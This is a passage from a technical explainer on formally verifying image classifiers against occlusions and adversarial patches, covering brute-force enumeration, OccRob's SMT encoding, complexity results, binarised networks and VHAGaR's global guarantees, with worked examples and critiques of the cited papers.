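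The 11-pixel figure may also be too high because of how errors were counted. According to the general description of the experiments, all methods were evaluated on 200 random test images with "random targeted attacks", in which only a change to one randomly chosen wrong label counts. If that applies here, a square that turned a 3 into a 5 would not count when the chosen label was 7, and the certified squares would be smaller if every wrong label counted. The same caution applies to the hue figures.

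### When trying everything is enough

The number of images to test is easy to work out. A square with side s fits into a 28×28 image in (29 − s)² positions. Adding these up for every side from 1 to 28 gives

28² + 27² + … + 1² = 7,714.

A small network can classify that many digits in about a second.

Testing every mask position is manageable for larger images too. Two years before Semantify-NN, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, moved a fixed mask over 224×224-pixel ImageNet photographs and tested 33,856 positions, which implies a 41×41-pixel mask. On a laptop with a graphics card, this took 238 seconds per photograph for VGG-19, a large convolutional network, or about 7 milliseconds per position. The test needs no access to the network's internals, so they could also run tests of this kind on commercial services such as Google's.

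Testing every position also shows how many cause an error, which a proof or a single counterexample does not. On average across ten photographs, the mask changed VGG-19's label at 1,657 positions (about 5%) and the label of the closely related VGG-16 at 4,635 (about 14%).

At the same 7 milliseconds per image, the cost of testing a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 photograph depends heavily on what else may vary:

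| What may vary | Images to test | Time for one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Position of one patch with fixed content | 193² = 37,249 | about 4 minutes |
| Positions of two such patches | 37,249² ≈ 1.4 billion | about 113 days |
| Position and colour of one single-coloured patch | 37,249 × 256³ ≈ 625 billion | about 139 years |

The second row counts ordered pairs. If the two patches are identical, their order doesn't matter, and the work roughly halves. A machine a hundred times faster would finish the full set in a little over a day, so checking two patches is barely practical for a single photograph and far from practical for a whole test set. Mohapatra and colleagues give the same warning about combining kinds of change, such as moving the picture and covering part of it.

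Colour is less of a problem in greyscale. With 256 possible shades, the 7,714 possible squares on a digit give about two million images, which is still feasible to check.

#### Positions between the pixels

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that changes with continuous parameters, such as rotation and brightness, can't be enumerated, because there is always another value between any two that a program has tested. Pei and colleagues argue that they can be, because a digital image has whole-number coordinates and pixel values from 0 to 255. Many slightly different settings therefore produce the same image after rounding, and testing one setting from each group is enough. For brightness, they need at most 511 values, from −255 to 255.

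Both claims are correct, but they describe different versions of the problem. Semantify-NN lets pixels take any real value and blends neighbouring pixels when it rotates a picture, so the number of possible images is infinite. Pei and colleagues round the result, and their rotation moves each pixel to the nearest place on the grid without blending, so the number is finite. Their guarantee fits software that alters a stored image, but it fits the physical world less well, because the light on a scene changes before the camera rounds anything, and neighbouring pixels may round in different directions.

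Checking positions one by one also can't cover occlusions that don't line up with the pixel grid, which Guo and colleagues allow too. A 5×5 square has 576 whole-pixel positions on a digit image. Moving it in steps of 1/256 of a pixel would raise that to about 35 million, and the positions between steps would still be unchecked.

Enumeration is also infeasible when the occluding square can have any content, because a 5×5 square has roughly 10⁶⁰ possible patterns at each position. Limiting how much each pixel can change still leaves too many. With ε = 0.1, a greyscale pixel can move by up to 25 levels in either direction, which gives 51²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁴², patterns. Chiang and colleagues avoid listing the patterns by using interval bounds, while Guo and colleagues encode position and content together as extra layers and use a solver to search them.

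## OccRob: turning the occlusion into part of the network

Trying every position of a square gives exact answers only when the square has fixed content and lines up with the pixel grid. Guo and colleagues wanted exact answers for rectangles that can lie anywhere, including between pixels, and that hold either one colour or a separate small change for each pixel. Their tool, OccRob, places a small network in front of the classifier. This network takes the rectangle's position as input and outputs the occluded image, which the classifier then labels. An existing verifier can treat both networks as one and search all positions together.

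### Why a direct search is too slow

OccRob uses *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solving. An SMT solver takes a list of conditions that combine logic ("and", "or", "not") with arithmetic and determines whether any values meet all of them. To check a classifier, OccRob uses the solver to search for an occluded image on which another label scores at least as high as the original one. The solver either returns such an image as a counterexample or proves that none exists, which means the classifier is locally robust. Given enough time, it always reaches one of these two results, so the method is sound and complete.

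OccRob uses Marabou, a solver that specialises in neural networks. The tutorial slides *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* show how to build a query by adding linear equations for the weighted sums and a separate constraint for each ReLU. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a later version.

Linear equations are easy for a computer to solve, but each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, depending on whether its input is negative. The smallest network that Guo and colleagues tested has 70 ReLUs, so there are up to 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, combinations of cases. A good solver can often rule out most of them in bulk, but this isn't guaranteed. The problem is NP-complete even for an occlusion of a single colour, so no known method is fast in every case.

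The direct way to encode an occlusion is to require that each pixel either lies under the rectangle and takes its covered value, or lies outside it and keeps its original value. A 28×28 image of a digit needs 784 of these conditions on top of the classifier's ReLUs, and general-purpose solvers couldn't solve the resulting problem in practice. OccRob expresses the same conditions as layers of neurons, which need fewer constraints and are what Marabou is built to handle.

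### From a position to an occluded image

The formula for a covered pixel is the one used earlier for multiform occlusions:

x′ = x − s(x − ζ).

Here ζ is the covering colour and s is the degree of cover, so with s = 0.5 the pixel is halfway between its original value x and ζ.

The extra network has to work out s for every pixel from the position of the rectangle. Let the rectangle start at row a and column b, and let it be w rows high and h columns wide. For the pixel in row i and column j, the calculation has four steps, one per layer:

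1. Two neurons per row measure how far the row lies outside the rectangle. ReLU(a − i) is the distance above its first row, and ReLU(i − (a + w − 1)) is the distance below its last. Two neurons per column do the same with b and h.
2. One neuron per row subtracts both distances from 1 and applies a ReLU. The result, rᵢ, is 1 for a covered row, 0 for a row at least one full step outside, and a fraction in between. The columns get a matching value cⱼ.
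3. One neuron per pixel combines the two: s = ReLU(rᵢ + cⱼ − 1). A pixel is fully covered only if both its row and its column are.
4. The last layer computes x + s(ζ − x), which is the formula above in a different order. The original image supplies the fixed numbers in this layer, so OccRob builds a new one for every image, as Semantify-NN does for brightness.

The colour ζ is also a fixed number in the last layer. If it were a variable, the layer would have to multiply two unknowns, s and ζ, which a layer of this kind can't do. Each run for a uniform occlusion therefore covers only one colour, so a proof for black tape doesn't extend to white tape.

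When a patterned rectangle lies between pixels, the paper defines ζ as a weighted average of the surrounding pattern pixels. The printed formula weights each pattern pixel by its distance, so farther pixels count for more, and it gives 0/0 when the rectangle is perfectly aligned. Neither problem affects the experiments, because they use either a single colour, for which every weighted average is the same, or a multiform occlusion, which has its own simpler definition of ζ.

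Guo and colleagues call the number of added neurons reasonably small and point out that it doesn't depend on the classifier. However, it grows with the size of the image. For a 28×28 digit, the first three layers have 112 + 56 + 784 = 952 neurons, compared with about 1,300 in the largest classifier tested. For a 224×224 photograph, they would have 51,520.

### Four pixels, worked by hand

The paper illustrates the method on a 2×2 greyscale image with pixel values 0.4 and 0.6 in the first row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the second. The occlusion is one black pixel, so w = h = 1 and ζ = 0. The next table shows the calculation for three positions of the occlusion. The first two are from the paper, and the third applies the same rules to a position between all four pixels.

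| Step | a = 1, b = 2 | a = 1.5, b = 2 | a = 1.5, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of rows 1 and 2 above the occlusion | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Distance of rows 1 and 2 below it | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Row cover r | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Column cover c | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Pixel cover s | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New image x′ | 0.4, 0, 0.55, 0.72 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.55, 0.36 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.55, 0.72 |

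In the first position, the occlusion covers the top right pixel and turns it black. In the second, it sits halfway between the two pixels in the right-hand column and halves their values.

The paper's results for these two positions are correct, but its indexing has two problems. The formula for the first layer has b where w belongs. Taken literally, it would mark both rows as covered and blacken the whole right-hand column, which contradicts the printed result. The paper also pairs a with the width of the occlusion, although a selects the row in the example. This doesn't affect the reported tests, which use only squares, but anyone encoding a long strip of tape would need to correct it.

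The second image is the average of two others, one with the top right pixel black and one with the bottom right pixel black. In general, when a rectangle of one colour slides from one whole-pixel position to the next along a row or column, the images in between are weighted averages of the two end images. A classifier can label both end images correctly and still misclassify one in between, so testing only whole-pixel positions can't rule out errors.

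In the third position, the black pixel disappears altogether. By area it would cover a quarter of each of the four pixels, but the rule r + c − 1 gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. For larger rectangles, the rule differs from the true area only at the corners. A 5×5 square that is half a pixel off in both directions covers 16 pixels fully and 16 by half, and it leaves the four pixels at its corners unchanged. An exact answer from OccRob is therefore exact only for this rule, which approximates how a camera blends the edge of a sticker with the sign behind it.

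### A gap in the multiform case

In a multiform occlusion, each covered pixel has its own change Δ, between −ε and ε, and the formula becomes x′ = x + sΔ. Both s and Δ are now unknown, and layers made of weighted sums and ReLUs can't multiply two unknowns exactly. The correctness proof therefore writes the product using logarithms and exponentials. Marabou supports neither, so the program uses ReLU(s + Δ − 1) instead, with a second neuron per pixel for negative changes.

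This replacement is correct when a pixel is fully covered or uncovered. With Δ = 0.1, it gives 0.1 for s = 1 and 0 for s = 0. For partly covered pixels, its value is too small. A half-covered pixel with Δ = 0.1 should change by 0.05, but ReLU(0.5 + 0.1 − 1) is 0. With ε = 0.1, no pixel that is less than 90% covered can change.

A counterexample is still genuine, because a smaller Δ at the same position would produce the same image under the original formula. But a "robust" answer may be wrong, because the check can miss images in which changes to partly covered pixels change the label. The claim that OccRob is sound therefore holds for uniform occlusions at any position, but for multiform ones only at whole-pixel positions. Guo and colleagues mention the replacement in their proof sketch but still describe the approach as sound and complete.

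### Cutting the search into pieces

Even with the new encoding, a single query over all positions can time out on a network with only tens of ReLUs, so OccRob divides the work in two ways.

The first splits the range of rows and the range of columns into intervals and sends the solver a separate query for each pair of row and column intervals. The classifier is robust if the solver finds no counterexample for any query, so splitting doesn't change the result, and several processors can work on the queries in parallel.

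Smaller ranges help so much because they determine in advance whether many of the added neurons are active. If a lies between 5 and 6, then a − 20 is negative, so ReLU(a − 20) is 0 and the solver doesn't have to consider the case where that neuron is active. Suppose every interval runs from one whole position to the next. For a uniform occlusion on a digit, working through the layers this way determines the state of 948 of the 952 added neurons, leaving only the four at the rectangle's corners undetermined. Multiform occlusions are harder because the sign of each Δ is unknown. A 5×5 square between grid lines touches up to 36 pixels, which adds up to 72 undetermined neurons.

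The second technique sends a separate query for each wrong label, starting with the label that scored second highest on the uncovered image. The speed limit sign from the beginning scored 6.0 for "35" and 4.5 for "85", so OccRob would first look for an occlusion that produces "85". The search stops as soon as one query finds a counterexample. If the classifier is robust, OccRob has to check every wrong label and the order saves no time, although several small queries can still be faster than one large one.

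To measure the benefit, Guo and colleagues switched off one technique at a time on a medium-sized traffic sign network with multiform occlusions:

| Technique | Robust images | Non-robust images |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the positions | up to 8 times faster | up to 24 times faster |
| Likely labels first | some gain | up to 5 times faster |

Splitting also greatly reduced the number of time-outs. The paper first attributes the factors of 8 and 24 to the ordering of labels, but later, in describing the experiment, attributes them to splitting. The second explanation is more believable. All of these figures are best cases, so the average gain must be smaller.

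### Results on digits and traffic signs

The tests used six fully connected networks, three for MNIST digits and three for GTSRB traffic signs. They have between 70 and 1,300 ReLUs, far fewer than the photograph classifiers in earlier sections. The queries ran on a 32-core workstation with a limit of 60 seconds each.

For multiform occlusions, the researchers tested the first 30 images of each dataset with squares of 2×2 and 5×5 pixels and ε from 0.05 to 0.40. On the medium MNIST network, OccRob found counterexamples for 2 of the 30 digits at the weakest setting (2×2, ε = 0.05) and 22 at the strongest (5×5, ε = 0.40). Robust images took longer than non-robust ones because OccRob must finish every query before it can declare an image robust, but all were done within a few minutes.

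The weakest setting changes four pixels by a twentieth of the range from black to white. Two digits still changed label, so they must already have been very close to another class. At the strongest setting, only 8 of 30 digits (27%) stayed robust. The patch defence by Chiang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 59.7% on MNIST in a much harder test, against 5×5 patches with no limit on their content. Their interval bounds are far less precise than an SMT solver, but their network was trained for the purpose. A precise verifier evidently can't make up for a fragile network, though thirty images are too few for a close comparison.

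#### The missing traffic signs

The robust and non-robust digits add up to 30 for every MNIST network, but the traffic signs add up to only 23 for the small network, 21 for the medium one and 22 for the large one. Guo and colleagues don't explain why. The most likely reason is that they left out signs that the network misclassified even without occlusion. The three networks have accuracies of 83%, 79% and 81%, so we would expect them to classify about 25, 24 and 24 of 30 signs correctly. The actual totals are slightly lower but in the same order. Time-outs would be a poor explanation, because they would make the totals vary with the size and strength of the occlusion.

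If this is right, the share of robust signs should be calculated out of all 30, with the seven to nine missing signs counted as failures. A user wants to know how many of the 30 signs the network reads correctly and keeps reading correctly under occlusion.

#### Against the direct encoding

The comparison with the direct encoding uses uniform occlusions, because the direct encoding couldn't handle multiform ones. The researchers also gave it parallel processing and a form of splitting, because it timed out on almost everything without them. OccRob was still up to 30 times faster. The direct encoding timed out on about 8% of queries for the small MNIST network and over 70% for the two medium networks, and it failed on the two large ones.

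The main text states that OccRob "can always finish before the preset time threshold", but the appendix lists time-out rates for OccRob of 0.06% to 7.03%, depending on the network and the size of the occlusion. These must be percentages of queries, since 0.06% of 30 images is less than one image. With whole-step intervals, each digit would need up to 6,561 queries (27 × 27 = 729 pairs of intervals, with up to nine labels each), so 0.06% would be up to about four time-outs per digit.

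If even one query is unfinished and none of the others finds a counterexample, the right answer for that image is "don't know". The results for the digits have no such category, since their two counts always add up to 30, and the paper doesn't state how it counted images with unfinished queries. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so it isn't guaranteed with a 60-second limit.

### What the exact answers add

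A uniform occlusion at whole-pixel positions doesn't require a solver, because a program can test every position. OccRob's extra computation is useful only for fractional-pixel positions. These are realistic, since tape on a real sign never lines up with a camera's pixels. However, Guo and colleagues don't report how many digits or signs are robust at every whole-pixel position but fail at a fractional one. That number would show how much the exact method finds that simple testing misses.

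Multiform occlusions can't be listed one by one, so a solver is more useful for them. But all the multiform occlusions tested lie inside an L∞ ball of radius ε, which older verifiers can already handle. At ε = 0.05, such a verifier might have proved many of the robust cases without any occlusion layers, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. Unlike a verifier that checks the whole ball, OccRob can certify a digit that withstands changes to any square of 25 pixels but not to all 784 pixels at once. There are likely to be more such digits as ε grows.

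Setting ε to 1 and keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1 would turn the multiform occlusion into an adversarial patch. The tests only go up to ε = 0.40, where a black pixel can become dark grey but not white, so they don't cover the printed stickers and eyeglass frames that caused so many misclassifications in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Guo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first work on formally verifying robustness to occlusion, but they list three earlier methods in their survey of related work. Mohapatra and colleagues, and Sallami and colleagues with an interval-based method, checked only uniform occlusions at whole positions. Chiang and colleagues certified networks against patches of any content. It would be more accurate to say that OccRob was probably the first to search fractional positions and multiform colouring with a solver.

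### Later verifiers

Guo and colleagues expected their encoding to extend easily to convolutional networks, because the added layers don't depend on the classifier and the encoding would benefit directly from any improvement in the underlying solver. Later verifiers used other approaches.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen did include convolutional networks, and occlusion is one of their six semantic perturbations. Their program, VHAGaR, uses *mixed-integer programming*, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers (here 0 or 1, to choose between the two cases of a ReLU). It looks for a guarantee over all possible inputs instead of one given image, which is a different and harder problem.

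Nakagawa and colleagues still work with a single image and, like OccRob, let the solver find the patch's position. They start from an exact mixed-integer model with one binary variable for each ReLU and one for each group of pixels the attacker may change. They then remove these variables in two steps.

The first step replaces the yes-or-no choice in each ReLU with algebraic conditions. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, since the output equals either 0 or the input. The last condition contains products of unknowns, so the method treats every such product as a new unknown and collects them in a matrix. It then requires only that the matrix be *positive semidefinite*, which is weaker than requiring the entries to be true products, since every matrix of true products is positive semidefinite. Solvers can handle the resulting *semidefinite program* much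 more easily, but the method is no longer complete.

The second step replaces the choice of groups with the Group-Lasso condition described earlier, a single limit on the sum of the changes. This cut the computing time to less than 3% of what the version with explicit choices needed. It weakened the proofs only slightly, raising the highest advantage a wrong label could reach by 0.34% on average. Two cruder replacements, letting every group change by the full amount and using a plain L2 ball, were about as fast but much looser.

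The groups divide the image along fixed borders, but a real patch can cross them. A patch the size of one group can overlap four groups. If the L2 size of the whole patch is at most ε, the L2 sizes of its four parts add up to at most 2ε, so the Group-Lasso set for two groups contains the patch in every position, including fractional ones. However, this set also contains many images that no single patch could produce.

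*FocusBranch* proves that a classifier's label stays the same under any change to a given number of pixels, whether or not they are neighbours. When its estimate over all choices of pixels is too loose, it splits the problem, either by fixing one more pixel as changed or by using a *covering design*, a collection of larger pixel sets picked so that every permitted choice lies inside at least one of them. Proving the label for each larger set proves it for all the choices within that set. The program outperformed earlier verifiers on 13 image classifiers. Like any L0 guarantee, this is a much stricter condition than robustness to an occlusion of the same size.

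Another approach is to give the verifier a set of example images and have it prove robustness over their convex hull. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) applies this to networks that estimate an object's position and orientation. Proofs took between 5 and 26 minutes on average, depending on the images, and the verifier confirmed robustness in about 94% of the cases where the network's estimates for the example images were acceptable. Convex hulls suit a sliding patch well because the images between two neighbouring positions in a row are weighted averages of the two end images. A hull that contains both end images therefore includes every fractional position between them, without a special network to generate them.

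## How far exact verification can go: binarised networks and guarantees for all inputs

OccRob took minutes per image on networks with at most 1,300 ReLUs. A better solver might be faster, or the problem might be too hard for any program to solve quickly. Guo and colleagues state that checking a ReLU network against occlusions is NP-complete, even when the occlusion has a single colour. Whether this is true depends on details such as whether the occlusion can lie between pixels.

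### What NP-completeness means

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does some occlusion change this label?" is in NP because the occlusion itself is the evidence, and a program can check it by running the classifier once, though finding it may take far longer.

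A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is *NP-complete*. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so a solver may still be quick on the networks people train in practice.

The best-known NP-complete problem is *satisfiability*, or SAT, in which one must decide whether some choice of values makes a given formula true. The formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". To prove that another problem is NP-hard, one has to translate every SAT formula, or every instance of some other NP-hard problem, into it. A translation in the opposite direction doesn't prove hardness, because an easy problem can be a special case of a hard one. For example, finding the shortest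 round trip through a set of towns is NP-hard in general, but if all the towns lie on one straight road, the solution is to drive from one end to the other and back.

### The gap in OccRob's proof

The proof by Guo and colleagues relies on the *reachability problem* for neural networks, the problem of deciding whether an input within given limits can produce an output within given limits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that this problem is NP-complete, repairing flaws in earlier proofs. Guo and colleagues join their occlusion layers to the classifier, point out that checking the combined network is an instance of reachability, and conclude that this check must be NP-complete too.

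The occlusion problem is an instance of reachability, so it is no harder than reachability and is therefore in NP. This doesn't show that it is equally hard, because some instances of reachability are easy. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because a program can try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and solve a linear problem for each.

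The occlusion problem also has unusually few free inputs. In the combined network of Guo and colleagues, only the row and column of the occlusion vary. The usual proofs of hardness give the network one input per variable of a SAT formula, so the number of inputs grows with the formula. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which Guo and colleagues cite for the hardness of reachability, lists the effect of fixing the dimensionality as an open question.

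The problem is easy with one fixed colour and whole-pixel positions, since there is at most one position per pixel to test. The proof does not cover fractional positions or colours that can take any real value.

#### One real number can be enough

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues largely close this gap in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, a preprint from October 2026. They study ReLU networks whose only input is a real number between 0 and 1, and prove that reachability is NP-complete even with only four neurons per layer, as long as the number of layers is not limited. With one neuron per layer, reachability can be decided in polynomial time. The cases of two and three neurons are open.

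Their proof encodes a list of true-or-false values in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". The network reads the digits one at a time and checks the formula as it goes. Other neurons detect inputs that aren't close to a valid list.

Bournez and colleagues don't discuss occlusion, but a short argument extends their result to it. As a black one-pixel square slides off the white corner pixel of an otherwise black image, OccRob's blending rule gives that pixel every value from 0 to 1. A classifier can pass this value to one of Bournez and colleagues' hard networks and change its label if the output meets the required condition. The claim by Guo and colleagues is therefore true for fractional positions and networks of any depth, although their proof doesn't establish it. The same argument works for a fixed square whose colour can be any real number.

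Both arguments need unlimited precision. An 8-bit greyscale pixel has 256 = 4⁴ levels, so it can store only four base-4 digits. The next table summarises the cases for ReLU networks:

| What may vary | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whole-pixel position, fixed colour | Polynomial: test every position |
| Whole-pixel position, 256 shades of grey | Polynomial: test every position and shade |
| Fractional position or real-valued colour, any number of layers | NP-complete |
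| Fractional position or real-valued colour, fixed number of layers | Polynomial, but often impractical |
| A separate real value for each pixel, in a window that may grow | NP-hard even with one hidden layer |

The fourth row follows from counting. If only one number varies, each of the N neurons in the first layer switches on or off at most once, so the layer cuts the number's range into at most N + 1 pieces. Each further layer can cut every piece into up to N + 1 smaller ones. Three layers of 100 neurons therefore give at most about a million pieces, and thirty layers could give up to about 10⁶⁰.

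For the last row, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that for networks with one hidden layer and one output, it is coNP-hard to prove that the output stays below a threshold throughout a region. CoNP-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for questions about whether no counterexample exists. The pixel values allowed in a multiform occlusion form such a region.

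### Binarised networks: testing a few colours is enough

A real-valued colour is much easier to handle if the network passes on less information. In a *binarised neural network*, each hidden neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. These networks suit small devices because they need little computing power. Goyal and Dutta give a polynomial-time method for checking them against uniform occlusions of any colour.

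Fix the position of the occlusion and let c be its colour. All the covered pixels equal c and the others keep their values, so the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron has the form

z = mc + q.

Here m is the sum of the neuron's weights on the covered pixels, and q is the contribution of the uncovered pixels plus the bias (a constant). The neuron's weighted sum, mc + q, changes sign at most once, at c = −q/m. Later layers receive only the +1s and −1s, so the network's output can't change between two neighbouring switch points. N first-layer neurons give at most N switch points, so a program needs to test only a limited number of colours.

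ReLU networks lack this property because they pass on the size of the sum as well as its sign, so later layers can create new switch points.

#### Two neurons, worked by hand

Take an image of three pixels, (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), and an occlusion that covers the first two. The first neuron adds all three pixels and subtracts 1.1. The second subtracts the two covered pixels from the third and adds 0.9. Under an occlusion of colour c, their sums are

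z₁ = 2c + 0.5 − 1.1 = 2c − 0.6

z₂ = −2c + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 − 2c.

The neurons therefore switch at 0.3 and 0.7. Their outputs are n₁ and n₂, and the network assigns label "A" if n₂ − n₁ + 1 is at least zero and "B" otherwise. On the original image both outputs are +1, so the label is "A".

| Colour c | n₁ | n₂ | n₂ − n₁ + 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | −1 | +1 | 3 | A |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | +1 | +1 | 1 | A |
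| Above 0.7 | +1 | −1 | −1 | B |

Three colours, one from each row, settle the question for all colours: the network isn't robust, because a pale occlusion changes the label.

The algorithm as Goyal and Dutta print it would miss this. It tests every switch point and one colour 0.1 below the lowest, which here means 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. All three give "A", so the algorithm would return "robust". The second neuron's sum falls as c rises, so its output is still +1 at 0.7 and changes only just above it. The paper's own example doesn't reveal the problem, because both of its neurons have rising sums. (They also switch at −1 and −1.5, which aren't valid pixel values.)

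To fix this, the program should also test one colour between each pair of neighbouring switch points and one above the highest, which makes at most 2N + 1 colours per position. The printed running time also wrongly multiplies the sizes of all the layers together, which would grow exponentially with depth. Running a network once takes only the sum of the products of neighbouring layer sizes. With both corrections, the claim of polynomial time holds.

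For ordinary greyscale images, the method may not save any work. A 5×5 square has 576 positions on an MNIST digit. With 500 first-layer neurons, the corrected algorithm runs the network up to about 577,000 times, while testing all 256 shades takes only about 147,000 runs. But the method also covers all the values between those shades. It could cover fractional positions in a similar way, since the pixel values change linearly as a square slides from one position to the next along a row.

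#### When every pixel is free

Goyal and Dutta also prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if each covered pixel can take its own value from 0 to 255. Their proof turns a SAT formula into an occlusion problem. Each pixel stands for one variable, and a first layer turns values above 127.5 into +1 ("true") and the rest into −1 ("false"). A neuron for "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2, which is negative only if all three are −1. To join m such conditions with "and", another neuron sums their outputs and subtracts m − 1, so the result is negative unless all of them are +1. The label changes exactly when the pixel values make the formula true, so finding a harmful occlusion is as hard as solving SAT.

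In this construction, the occlusion window covers the entire image. Adding pixels that the network ignores extends the result to windows that cover only a small part of the image, such as 1%. The number of covered pixels still has to grow with the formula.

The result therefore doesn't show that a patch of fixed size is hard to check. For a 5×5 patch, the first layer of a binarised network divides the possible contents into at most roughly N²⁵ regions, which is polynomial in N, the number of first-layer neurons. But with 100 such neurons there could be more than 10²³ regions for each patch position, which would make the check infeasible in practice.

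### VHAGaR: one guarantee for every image

All these methods start from a given image, but a traffic sign classifier receives photographs that nobody could have checked in advance. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen designed VHAGaR to give a guarantee that covers every possible image.

For any useful classifier, some images lie so close to the border between two classes that a tiny change alters their label. VHAGaR therefore considers only images that the network classifies with enough confidence. The *confidence* of a network in class c is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class. The speed limit sign from the beginning scored 6.0 for "35" and 4.5 for "85", so the network's confidence in "35" was 1.5.

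A classifier is *δ-globally robust* for class c if no allowed occlusion changes the label of any image whose confidence in c is at least δ. VHAGaR searches for the smallest such δ. In the invented example, the tape changed the label of a sign with confidence 1.5, so δ for "35" must be above 1.5.

The threshold applies to the confidence before occlusion, which a system in use may not know, since the sign may have been taped before the camera saw it. If patches can have any content, the threshold can be applied to the photograph instead. When a patch turns a clean image into the photograph, another patch in the same place can turn it back, so a photograph with confidence above the threshold has the same label as the clean image would have had. This argument fails for black squares, because blackening a region can't restore what was there.

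#### Two copies of the network

VHAGaR turns the question around and searches for the most confident image that an occlusion can still push into another class. The threshold lies just above the confidence of that image. The mixed-integer program contains two copies of the network, one for the unknown image and one for its occluded version. For a ReLU with input z, output y and known limits l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u positive, it uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

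y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these conditions force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables, and having two copies doubles that number.

The uncovered pixels bring the number of variables back down because they are identical in both copies. A neuron in a convolutional layer that receives only uncovered pixels has the same output in both copies, so one variable can represent both outputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give an example with a 4×4 image, a black square over one corner pixel and four neurons in the first layer. Three of the neurons don't receive the corner pixel, so the program needs three fewer variables. The fourth gives the pixel a positive weight, so blackening it can only lower the neuron's output. The program adds this as an inequality and derives further ones for the next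 layer.

For a 3×3 black square near the centre of an MNIST digit, VHAGaR found the exact threshold in 0.9 minutes on average. Without either the links between the copies or the preliminary attack that finds good starting points, the same program still had a wide gap between its lower and upper limits after three hours. With the links but no attack, it also took 0.9 minutes, so the links account for nearly all of the speedup.

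The solver can be stopped at any time. Its lower limit is the highest confidence among the counterexamples found so far, and its upper limit is a threshold it has already proved sufficient.

#### Results for black squares

One test was to find the confidence in "2" above which a 3×3 black square at the centre of the image can't change a convolutional network's classification to "3". VHAGaR found the exact threshold within the three-hour limit, while Marabou, the solver that OccRob uses, still had a gap of 86.6 between its upper and lower bounds.

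Marabou wasn't designed for this task, so the researchers used it to test one threshold after another. In all their occlusion tests, its average upper limit was between 148% and 324% of the highest confidence any image can reach, so a guarantee for images above such a threshold covers no images.

The next table shows more of VHAGaR's results. Each confidence is a percentage of the highest confidence any image can reach, averaged over pairs of original and wrong classes. The squares start at row 14 and column 14, except where the table lists 25 positions. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

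| Network and black square | Threshold | Most confident dataset image that changed class | Most confident dataset image overall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 neurons, 3×3 | 9% | 1% | 30% | 0.9 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons, 5×5 | 20% | 4% | 30% | 0.4 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons, 5×5 in 25 positions | 37% | 10% | 30% | 3.3 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons, 9×9 | 36% | 9% | 30% | 1.2 min |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons, 9×9 | 40% | 10% | 42% | 1.1 min |
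| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons, 9×9 | 32–33% | 5% | 46% | 19 min |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons, 9×9 | 31–48% | 7% | 43% | 85 min |

Letting the 5×5 square move among 25 neighbouring positions raised the threshold from 20% to 37%, slightly above the threshold for a fixed 9×9 square. The tests didn't include a square that could be anywhere in the image.

The thresholds behind these averages also differ widely between classes. For a 5×5 square on the smaller MNIST network, a confidence above 2 in "5" rules out a change to "4", but ruling out a change to "0" requires a confidence above 13. A guarantee against every wrong label needs the highest of these thresholds, so it covers fewer images than one would expect from the averages.

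VHAGaR can also handle adversarial patches with no limit on the pixel values. For patches of up to 9×9 pixels on the larger MNIST network, the average threshold was 61%, compared with 40% for a black square. VHAGaR took 0.7 minutes for these patches.

#### The cost of including meaningless images

"Every possible image" means every combination of pixel values between 0 and 1, and nearly all of these look like static. If a black square changes the label of a single static image that the network classifies with high confidence, the threshold has to be above that confidence, even if no camera would ever produce the image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that the guarantee could in theory be limited to meaningful images, but that this would require a formal definition of them, which generally doesn't exist.

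The third column of the table gives an idea of how much higher the threshold must be to cover all images, including static. The researchers applied the occlusions to 70,000 dataset images and recorded the most confident one that changed class. For the 9×9 square on the smaller MNIST network, that image had a confidence of 9%, so a threshold just above 9% would have been enough for the whole dataset. The guarantee for all images needs a threshold of 36%. Some of the difference may come from realistic digits that aren't in the dataset, rather than from static.

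On this network, the most confident digit in the dataset reaches only 30% confidence on average, so the guarantee against the 9×9 square, although correct, typically covers none of the real digits. The guarantee against the 3×3 square has a threshold of 9%, so it covers some of them, but the paper doesn't report how many.

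## Traffic signs under PatchCleanser: proving that no small patch can change the label

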